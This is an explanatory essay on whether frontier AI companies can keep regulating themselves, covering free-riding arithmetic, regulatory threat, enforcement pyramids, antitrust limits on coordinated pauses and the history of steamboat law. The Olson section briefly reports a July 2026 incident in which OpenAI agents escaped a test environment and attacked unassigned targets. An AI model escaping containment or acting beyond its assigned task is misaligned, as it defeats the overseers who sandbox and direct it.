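# Whether AI developers can keep governing themselves

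## What does self-governance mean here, and why might it not last?

Self-governance in artificial intelligence means that the companies that build AI systems write, check and enforce their own safety rules. This has been the usual arrangement for the most capable general-purpose models from the start. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, recounts that private firms built those models with private capital for commercial ends, and that no government designed a framework for them first. According to Stanford's AI Index, nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry.

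Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and states what it will do if it finds them. They also make voluntary commitments, public promises that no law requires and that carry no stated penalty.

A common argument is that self-governance cannot last, because technologies with large effects on the economy, military power and public safety rarely stay under the sole control of the firms that sell them. Toner and McCauley (2024), two former OpenAI directors, argued in The Economist that the companies should not govern themselves (*AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board*). A person could accept their view of what should happen and reject the prediction that self-governance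 will end, or the reverse.

As of December 2026, AI developers still write most of the day-to-day rules and do most of the checking. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and so has the European Union, with its AI Act. In September six AI companies and the president signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Federal testers examine some new models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let government block a training run or a release, and OpenAI's co-founders argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. No new law had passed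 in the eleven weeks since Amodei's previous call of this kind (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and government control

Self-governance, or self-regulation, means that companies write, check and enforce the rules for their own conduct, alone or through an industry body, with no specific legal duty behind those rules. The OECD's *Regulatory Alternatives* cites the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as an early success. The programme began in Canada in 1984 and had spread to more than 40 countries by 2002.

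Under co-regulation, law sets duties or goals, and companies or industry bodies write or check much of the detail. American stockbrokers work under such a system. FINRA, an industry-funded body, writes their rules, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves or changes them. Thomas (2026) describes this system in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* and wants to copy it for AI.

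Under direct government control, a public agency sets the requirements and judges for itself whether a product meets them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, whose makers must show that a device is safe and effective before they sell it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates the FDA's accountability as strong, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw its authorisation.

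These arrangements have no sharp boundaries between them. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, found that scholars and practitioners use the terms inconsistently, so it used a five-step scale from earlier work by Bartle and Vass. The scale runs from statutory schemes that regulator and industry run together down to "tacit" self-regulation, which has no statute and almost no government involvement. One step above tacit is "facilitated" self-regulation, where government openly encourages a private scheme without putting a statute behind it. The September accord, which a president signed, seems to belong there.

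Law can also set requirements for schemes that remain nominally private. The EU's audiovisual media directive, in the chapter *General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services*, requires member states to foster self-regulation through codes of conduct, which must provide for independent monitoring and effective sanctions. Voluntary commitments in the AI industry don't have to meet these requirements.

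We learn little from the labels, so it helps to ask three plainer questions about any arrangement: who writes the rule, who checks compliance, and who can stop a release. Releasing a frontier model means offering it to customers or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule? | Who checks compliance? | Who can stop a release, or a seller? |
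|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety framework | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers it invites | The developer |
| FINRA, for stockbrokers | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA's examiners | FINRA can suspend or bar a broker, who can appeal to the SEC and then the courts |
| FDA, for medical devices | Congress and the FDA | FDA reviewers, using the maker's evidence | The FDA |

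Pure self-regulation has the most trouble with checking compliance. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models while they run, points out that a certificate is worth something only if an independent party backs it. Almost by definition, an industry whose members are the only standard-setters cannot supply that party, however sincere they are. Well-meaning outsiders cannot immediately fill the gap either, because most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) observed. The same commentary named several outside groups that already have much of the skill, and said that what is lacking is a system that requires or rewards their work.

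### The argument in steps

Stated as premises, the case against self-governance lasting runs like this:

1. Frontier AI has large effects on the economy, on national security and on public safety.
2. Each of these effects gives some public body a reason to act and a power to act.
3. Companies cannot credibly bind themselves on matters where their interests conflict with the public's.
4. So purely private rule over frontier AI does not last.

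The claim about large effects is empirical, and events in 2026 have made it hard to deny. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which, according to CSIS, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared today's AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. Amodei also thinks there is a decent chance of significant and lasting job losses. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while talking of a potential $30 trillion market. Developers have commercial reasons to call their products momentous, so the vulnerabilities should count for more here than the market forecast.

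The claim about public bodies has two parts. The first is that an agency, a court or a legislature holds a given power, which lawyers can mostly check by reading statutes. The second is that it has enough reason to use that power, which depends on its incentives. Security is the clearest case for both. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, and it needed no AI statute. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts more of this, because a state will probably tolerate fewer vetoes from the company that made a model once that model becomes strategically indispensable.

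But a government's dependence on AI labs may also give it more reason to take control of them. An article in Just Security drew the lesson from Mythos that a government that declines to regulate the strongest labs still needs them, and so stays exposed to companies it may be quarrelling with. That dependence arguably also leaves the government less free to confront them.

The claim that companies cannot credibly bind themselves is almost entirely about incentives. It is consistent with companies sometimes restraining themselves. VandeHei and Allen report, for example, that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that wrote its own rule can rewrite it. Thomas cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee for new models, which the company justified by saying that unilateral commitments made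 little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". An agreement among several developers does not obviously solve this problem, since *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that such an agreement does not bind the developers who make it.

AI companies that govern themselves have a conflict of interest. The regulator and the regulated party are the same, as Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* puts it, and little beyond reputation enforces the rules. On the day of the September accord, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of those offerings. When reporters asked President Trump the same day why anyone should trust technology leaders to self-regulate, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted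 at White House* (2026) records both remarks. Even if Trump is right about the people, his answer does not address what happens when a promise becomes expensive to keep, possibly under different managers.

Amodei (2026) offers a better reply. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers until its rivals copy them. His evidence is partly anecdotal. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take an interest in the practice. If these forces are as strong as he believes, private restraint can spread without law. But even Amodei, the mechanism's leading defender, does not think it is enough, and the same essay outlines legislation because he believes only law can ensure that every company complies.

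Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a body with a reason and the power to act may still fail to act. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would give a new federal board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. A single objection from Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked it that day. Some people would count that as a good result. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path toward a self-regulation standard. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and impose costs that startups cannot afford.

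A government's power to act can help self-regulation work and even prolong it. According to the OECD, firms join voluntary schemes to improve their reputation and in the hope of avoiding more burdensome rules. When the threat of regulation is believable, an industry may deal with a problem itself, so the government never has to carry out the threat.

A further premise would close the gap, namely that governments with a reason and the power to act eventually do so. Some writers assume this. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, lists among its starting assumptions that a technology with such security implications will eventually need some governance. Others appeal to history. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, presents voluntary commitments as a normal early stage, after which law takes over the practices that worked, as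 happened in aviation. That is an empirical generalisation about other industries and needs evidence from them. The premise also leaves open when governments would act. It could be 2027 or 2050, and at the present speed of AI development the difference is enormous.

### What would count as lasting?

People who disagree about whether self-governance can persist are often talking about different things. The word has at least three readings.

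In the strictest sense, frontier AI developers govern themselves only while no binding law applies to them. By that definition self-governance has already ended, because several such laws exist. The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and California's governor signed a law on frontier models in September 2025. Anyone still debating whether self-governance can last must be using a different definition.

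In a looser sense, self-governance lasts as long as companies keep writing the rules within a legal framework, and the evidence so far suggests that it is lasting. CSIS found that the American state bills closest to what developers already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Companies legally required to have a safety framework still choose most of its wording. Wu (2025) sees something similar in both the United States and China, where the technology industry increasingly acts as a co-regulator alongside central and local authorities. Strictly speaking, all of this is co-regulation. Whether it also counts as self-governance depends on whether who drafts the text matters more than the legal duty behind it.

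In the remaining sense, self-governance means that the company alone decides when to release a model. Developers can lose this control while still helping to write the rules. Thomas, for example, proposes an industry body modeled on FINRA, with compulsory membership and a federal agency above it. Developers would help write the safety rules, probably in more detail than today, but the body could suspend a model that one of them had released in breach of those rules.

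In April 2026, Rost reported that there was still no institution with the power to make a frontier lab delay or withdraw a release. June's export controls made that less true, but they did not create a general requirement to get permission before releasing a model. A presidential order that month invited developers to share models with federal evaluators. Koonin, who is sceptical about how much regulation can achieve, notes that under its text, the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. The dispute over self-governance is therefore most open on release decisions.

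Timing also matters most here. If a model can do irreversible harm, a penalty afterwards is a poor substitute for being able to prevent the harm. Open weights make this problem worse because, as *Who Can Say No?* observes, once a developer has published them there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

Even strict government control over releases would not cover a company's internal use of its models. Developers now use their strongest models to help build the next ones, and a model can do that work without ever being released. Amodei's November proposal includes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model in this way. It is therefore harder to say who could stop a company from using a model internally than who could stop a release.

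## Why would competing companies restrain themselves?

A company will usually hold back its own model only if it gains more than it loses by doing so. That is less likely when several companies are racing, because most of the benefit of one company's caution goes to others, including its rivals. Economists studied this problem for decades before anyone applied it to AI, often in the context of trade unions or polluting factories.

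### Six companies and one shared risk

Suppose six companies develop frontier models, and a serious accident at any of them would hurt them all because customers and governments would stop trusting the whole industry. Restraint means spending money or time to make such an accident less likely, for example by testing longer or releasing later. Suppose restraint costs a company 10 and lowers the expected loss by 4 for each of the six companies, including itself.

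A company that restrains itself alone pays 10, gets back 4 and so loses 6. If all six do it, each pays 10, gets back 24 and gains 14. Every company would rather live in the world where all six hold back than in the world where none does. But each company controls only its own decision, and its options look like this:

| Other companies that restrain themselves | Result if this company does too | Result if it doesn't |
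|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 14 | 20 |

A company is 6 better off without restraint, whatever the others do. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from other companies' restraint without practicing it yourself. If all six companies reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of 14, even though none of them is reckless or doubts that the danger is real.

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would have a net cost of 40 for each company. Restraint then has a second benefit if it makes the law less likely. Without that benefit, restraint leaves a company 6 worse off. Since 6 is 15 percent of 40, restraint is worthwhile for a company if it lowers the chance of the law by at least 15 percentage points.

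A 15-point reduction in the chance of a law is a lot to expect from one company's restraint. If each of the six companies achieved it, together they would lower the chance by 90 points, so the law would have to be almost certain without their restraint. A weaker threat is enough if lawmakers leave the industry alone while all six restrain themselves and pursue the law as soon as one stops. A 15 percent chance that the law will follow is then enough to deter a company from quitting. But this arrangement is fragile, because once one company quits, the other five can no longer hold off the law by restraining themselves, and each saves 6 by quitting too.

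Threats of this kind tend to fade, for example when a bill dies or the public starts worrying about something else. The next table shows how a weaker threat changes the sum, and how large a penalty for unrestrained companies would have to be to replace the threat.

| Fall in the chance of the law from one company's restraint | Expected cost avoided | Restraint compared with no restraint | Penalty that fills the gap |
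|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 10 | +4 | none |
| 15 points | 6 | 0 | none |
| 5 points | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 0 points | 0 | −6 | 6 |

A penalty of 6 has the same effect without any threat, provided that every offender pays it. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the penalty has to be 24. A modest fine with good inspection can therefore replace the threat of a harsh law that may never pass. A reward of 6 for careful companies, from customers or a government, would work equally well.

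AI companies keep asking for regulation, which looks odd from outside but makes sense given these numbers. A law that did nothing but make all six companies restrain themselves would leave each 14 better off. The same company can therefore fear a burdensome law and want a light one, and much of its lobbying will be about which it gets.

### Free riding in small groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it together. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to something that benefits them all, even when they all agree that they want it, unless they are forced to or receive a separate reward reserved for contributors.

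Frontier AI developers are a small group, and Olson thought small groups were different because one member may have so much at stake that it gains even after bearing the whole cost itself. By his test, a member acts alone if its share of the group's total benefit is larger than the cost divided by that total. In the worked example, one company's restraint costs 10 and brings the six companies a total benefit of 24, so a company would act alone if it received more than about 42 percent of the benefit. With equal shares, each company receives about 17 percent, so none would act alone.

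Suppose instead that one dominant company gets half the benefit. If it restrains itself, it receives 12, for a net gain of 2. The five smaller companies get 2.4 each without restraining themselves, so each gains slightly more than the leader. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He also expected small groups to spend too little on shared benefits, since a member that gets only part of the benefit of its spending will stop before reaching the amount that would be best for the group.

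For AI, this predicts that companies will show some voluntary restraint, but less than they would like, and that most of it will come from whoever has the most to lose. The evidence fits fairly well. Anthropic, which has just delayed a stage of training by six weeks, is also the company that Karpf describes as winning the race. But the same facts also fit a less flattering account, in which the leader wants everyone to slow down while it is ahead. A better test would be whether a leader accepts restraint even if it loses the lead as a result, and a six-week delay is too short to show that.

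Olson's theory could mislead here because it assumes self-interest. He accepted that altruists might act for a group but thought this rarely mattered in practice, and he wrote that his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic or religious organizations. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose founders say they started it because of the risks of AI, so it may belong partly in that category.

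The other problem with the worked example has the opposite effect. The example assumes that a company's restraint does the same amount of good whatever its rivals do next, but they may take its place. In an essay discussed at length in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the Anthropic Institute warned that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. If the new leader is less careful, the benefit of 4 could shrink to 1, or turn negative. At 1, the restrained company is 9 short, and the threat of law has to move by 22.5 points instead of 15.

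### Restraint to keep the law away

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a formal model of companies that restrain themselves to forestall political action. The model treats consumers who demand a law like a new competitor entering a market. Consumers have to bear the expense of organising and lobbying before they get anything, so companies can deter them by restraining themselves enough to leave little to campaign for. In most models of market entry, an established firm instead deters a newcomer by making entry itself less rewarding.

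Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 20, and campaigning for it would cost the public 5. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 15, the law would add only 5, no more than the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to pursue it. The public is no worse off than if it had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid providing the last 5. The model therefore predicts that voluntary restraint will fall short of what a law would require, and that it will grow when campaigning gets easier.

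Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on industrial releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. This is evidence that the mechanism exists, but the stand-in is loose, because a polluter in a place with many conservationists might also face a boycott or a lawsuit. Innes and Sam (2008) list avoiding boycotts and lawsuits among the other motives economists have proposed for voluntary pollution cuts, along with the hope of fewer inspections. They also mention that a company might cut its own pollution to bring about a tighter standard that its rivals will find harder to meet. People who suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that hurt smaller competitors attribute much the same motive to it.

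Heading off a law benefits every company, so Olson's problem arises again. If five companies behave well enough that the legislature doesn't act, the sixth benefits even if it does nothing. This is why the 15-point condition concerns what one company's restraint changes. Even a very strong threat to the whole industry can give each company little reason to act.

The model also assumes that the public knows what it is getting. People can roughly measure a factory's emissions, but they can't easily tell whether a developer's safety testing is worth 15 or 3. A company that can pass off 3 as 15 will forestall the law for very little money. This seems to me the weakest part of the theory of regulatory threat when applied to AI, and only outside checking would fix it.

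A voluntary agreement may also be a sign that the threat of regulation is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied schemes in which a government offers modest help and good publicity to firms that meet environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a cheap way to make traditional regulation unnecessary. Lyon's more general model allows for the gloomier possibility that governments use them when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible.

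The September 2026 accord between six AI companies and President Trump looks more like Lyon's gloomier case. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that earlier that month Trump had rejected the industry's own calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". The companies therefore probably didn't sign mainly because they feared a federal law during his presidency. They may have been worried about regulation by state legislatures or a later president.

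Fear of accidents may also lead companies to restrain themselves. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke compared six historical efforts, most of them in biology, and found that private restraint was more likely when the danger was vivid, the field was small and government looked ready to step in. The threat of government action seemed to be absent in one of the most successful cases, the campaign by the physicist Leo Szilard and others in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany. Loke warns that six cases can't show how much each factor matters. Still, the pattern resembles the summer of 2026. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) recounts that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked targets nobody had assigned to them, and that this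 was one of the two things that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. In the worked example, news like that raises the 4, and if that figure rose above 10, every company would hold back without any threat.

Companies that restrain themselves because they fear a law have less reason to continue once their restraint makes the law less likely. The law professor Aram Gavoor writes that effective self-regulation reduces the threat of outside regulation, and that companies adopt it partly for this purpose. An essay in City Journal quotes him and presents this as an advantage. But a company that no longer fears a law is in the bottom row of the second table, where restraint loses 6. Self-regulation of this sort lasts only if companies expect the threat to return when they behave worse.

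Enforcement sometimes recovers after it weakens. By 1982, the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. After a public backlash, they rose to 30 percent above that peak by 1984. A company that had relaxed completely in 1982 would have faced much heavier enforcement within two years.

### Sanctions that escalate

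The Clean Water Act figures come from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which gave regulators the idea of an enforcement pyramid. At the base, an inspector tries to persuade a company to comply. If persuasion fails, the inspector sends a warning letter. If the company still doesn't comply, it faces civil fines, then criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the permanent loss of its licence. Most cases should end near the bottom because the company knows that harsher penalties would follow.

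The reasoning starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The political scientist John Scholz applied the game to a regulator and a company, and showed that the regulator often does best with tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating as long as the company complies, punishing it when it cheats, and forgiving it once it complies again. A company that expects this treatment has a reason to comply in every round.

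Ayres and Braithwaite also arrived at tit-for-tat, but through Braithwaite's years of interviewing executives and watching inspectors at work in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He found that managers want to make money and also want to think of themselves as responsible people, and that the stronger motive can change from month to month. Tit-for-tat works with either motive. If a regulator only persuades, managers will exploit it when the money motive is stronger, but if it only punishes, it insults people who were trying to do the right thing, and they stop trying.

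A regulator with one severe sanction may be weaker than a regulator with several mild ones. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air. Politicians and the public will accept that only in extraordinary cases, and the stations know it, so the agency has hardly any power. In the worked example, a shutdown that would cost a company 200 but has a 2 percent chance of happening has an expected cost of 4, which is less than the 6 the company saves by cheating. A fine of 12 with a 60 percent chance has an expected cost of 7.2, which is more than the company saves.

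Federal policy towards AI has looked rather like the television case. The government has asked companies to cooperate through voluntary agreements, and in June it went almost straight to the top of the pyramid with export controls that, by Parekh's account, kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Congress has passed no frontier AI law that would provide steps in between. Companies may reasonably conclude that the government will ignore most lapses and then, unpredictably, do something drastic. That gives them a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but not necessarily to test models carefully.

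Braithwaite's fieldwork is somewhat encouraging about how well a full pyramid would work for AI. He found that nursing homes agreed to expensive improvements in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and managers explained that they did it "because it is the law". If that explanation is right, a legal duty changes some behaviour even when enforcement is weak, an advantage that voluntary commitments lack. The evidence is limited because the managers were talking to inspectors with a researcher in the room, and the book notes that people put their best self forward on such occasions. It also doesn't estimate how common each motive is.

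A more serious problem for AI is that tit-for-tat depends on a next round. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a purely profit-seeking company that the regulator deals with only once. AI developers deal with governments all the time, so governments have later chances to punish ordinary lapses. But if a model does irreversible harm the first time it is used, there may be no later round in which to punish anybody. Ayres and Braithwaite also want sanctions that remove the ability to do harm, such as the loss of a licence, for the some organisations that don't respond to incentives. No American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, so regulators can't use that sanction against developers.

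Ayres and Braithwaite also propose a halfway arrangement, which they call enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the state enforces them if the company does not. This would make a developer's safety framework close to law while leaving the drafting to the people who understand the models. It addresses the complaint that a company can rewrite its promises whenever they become inconvenient, but it requires an agency that can tell a strict framework from a lax one.

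### Competition and the stock market

The people who build frontier models describe their position much as Olson would have. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They also acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

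Thomas explains that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and may then lose the investors whose money it needs for the computing power to train its next model. The damage compounds, which the worked example leaves out. A company that pays 10 this year may face a cost of 15 next year because it has fallen behind.

Appeals for restraint achieve little against competitive pressure. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

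Selling shares to the public probably makes restraint harder. New shareholders pay a price based on expectations of fast growth, and delaying a model affects the next quarterly report. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company with bills of that size can't let revenue slip for long. A public listing also imposes some discipline, since the company has to disclose more and its shareholders can sue if it misleads them about risks. But those duties protect investors, who may willingly accept risks that the public would refuse.

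### Tying a company's hands from inside

A company under outside pressure to move fast can try to give decisions to people who feel less of that pressure. Anthropic has gone further in this than most companies that sell shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg* (Fortune, 2026) describes the structure set out in the company's October 2026 filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, and they keep its vote even after giving away most of their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

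Ordinary shareholders will therefore have almost no say, and they can't vote out a board that delays a profitable model. The board decides whether to hold back and which benefits to count. In the worked example, restraint has a benefit of 4 and a cost of 10 for a board that cares only about the company. The board will choose restraint on its own if it also values the harm avoided to everyone else at 6 or more.

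The voting rules allow the founders and trustees to choose caution but don't require it, so outsiders still have to trust their judgement. The founders also lose control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it. Shareholders without votes can still sell their shares, and if enough of them do, the company will find it harder to raise money and the board will feel the pressure that the structure was meant to protect it from.

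It is unclear whether insulation from shareholders has made Anthropic behave differently. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's changed commitment on pausing. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

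Anthropic was defending its general course before the statement. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". His essay of 30 November, published twelve days after the statement, adds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to. This position is reasonable if rivals would build it anyway, but every company in the six-company example could sincerely say the same and they would all still end up with 0.

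The two sides are partly answering different questions. The signers' charge is about safety, and Anthropic could be more careful than its competitors and still not be safe. They describe a company that believes in the danger and races anyway, which is what the theory of free riding predicts. Anthropic's unusual voting structure hasn't been enough to prevent this.

### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

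The obvious remedy for six companies that could each gain 14 by acting together is to sign an agreement. In September, Amodei proposed something close to this. He wanted regulation covering every American frontier developer, so that nobody lost out by slowing down, with common industry standards in the meantime. Parekh notes that Amodei preferred "checkpoints" based on what a model can do. For instance, a model able to break out of common test environments would need certified safety properties before release. Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

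Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They would therefore let a company slow down alone, which loses 6, but forbid companies from agreeing to slow down together, which gains 14, unless the government approves.

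Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause looks just like an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be promising each other not to build or sell new models for a time.

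The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead goes through versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal pact among the companies is the riskiest. The features that would make a pause hold, such as verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

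The companies also can't count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risks are catastrophic and fall on people who never bought the product. But finding out could take years of litigation, and a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of triple damages. In the worked example, if losing such a case would cost a company 70, a one-in-five chance of losing cancels the gain of 14.

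Olson's work gives a decent reason for the courts' suspicion. He distinguished goods that a group can share with any number of newcomers from goods that each member would rather share with fewer others. Safety from a shared accident is the first kind, while a high price is the second, because one firm's extra sales at that price reduce another's. An agreement to slow down could provide both, with fewer accidents and less pressure to cut prices or improve the product. A judge can't readily tell from the agreement which of these the companies wanted, and the companies may not be sure themselves.

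It is far from clear that the September exchange was an agreement. Three executives publicly endorsed a rival's essay, and Felstead's account of the law suggests that the plaintiffs will need to show more than similar public support. Even before any ruling, though, the suit can discourage further talks between the companies by making their lawyers nervous.

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it needed "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin, as Fortune reported. He said only that work could start without an exemption, though some people have read him as saying that none is necessary. Both men can be right, because a company can open itself to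 outside inspectors without consulting anybody, while a joint schedule for slowing down is legally risky until the government permits it.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about a waiver. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead takes a similar view. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and he wants new guidelines to describe when a pause would get a full hearing instead of automatic condemnation. Guidance would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

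Even if an agreement were legal, each company would still be 6 better off if it cheated. The agreement would therefore need inspectors, penalties and compulsory membership. The industry body that Thomas proposes would have all three, as well as legal protection. It is modeled on FINRA, which can set common standards for more than 3,000 competing brokerages without antitrust liability because a statute backs it. A law requiring developers to stop at a given level of capability would also solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead, writing in June, calls such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

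## How did earlier technologies come under law?

People who argue that self-governance will end usually cite the history of other technologies. They often mention aircraft and medicines, which now have some of the strictest safety laws.

A fairer test includes technologies with messier histories. Steamboat boilers, medicines, aircraft, nuclear energy, recombinant DNA, cryptography and internet platforms all had large effects and alarmed people at some point. They came under law in quite different ways, and in the United States the last three have only partly done so.

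### Explosions and poisonings

Robert Fulton and Robert Livingston started a commercial steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807, and Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law in 1838. Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky passed their own laws before then, but Mashaw (2008) explains in *Administration and "The Democracy"* that these achieved little. Some had hardly any content, and federal courts refused to apply Louisiana's rules to steamboats that crossed state lines, as most did.

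Congress regulated steamboat boilers only after several explosions. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and a safety bill died soon after leaving committee. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis. The government then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. The Senate passed a safety bill in early 1838. The House was still considering it in April when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151, and the bill became law in July. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) tell this history in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* and test whether the laws worked.

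Congress's 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* was a poor law. A boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars for each certificate. The act didn't define a sound boiler. Because boats travelled long distances, owners could choose among inspectors in many districts, and the inspectors competed for fees by being lenient.

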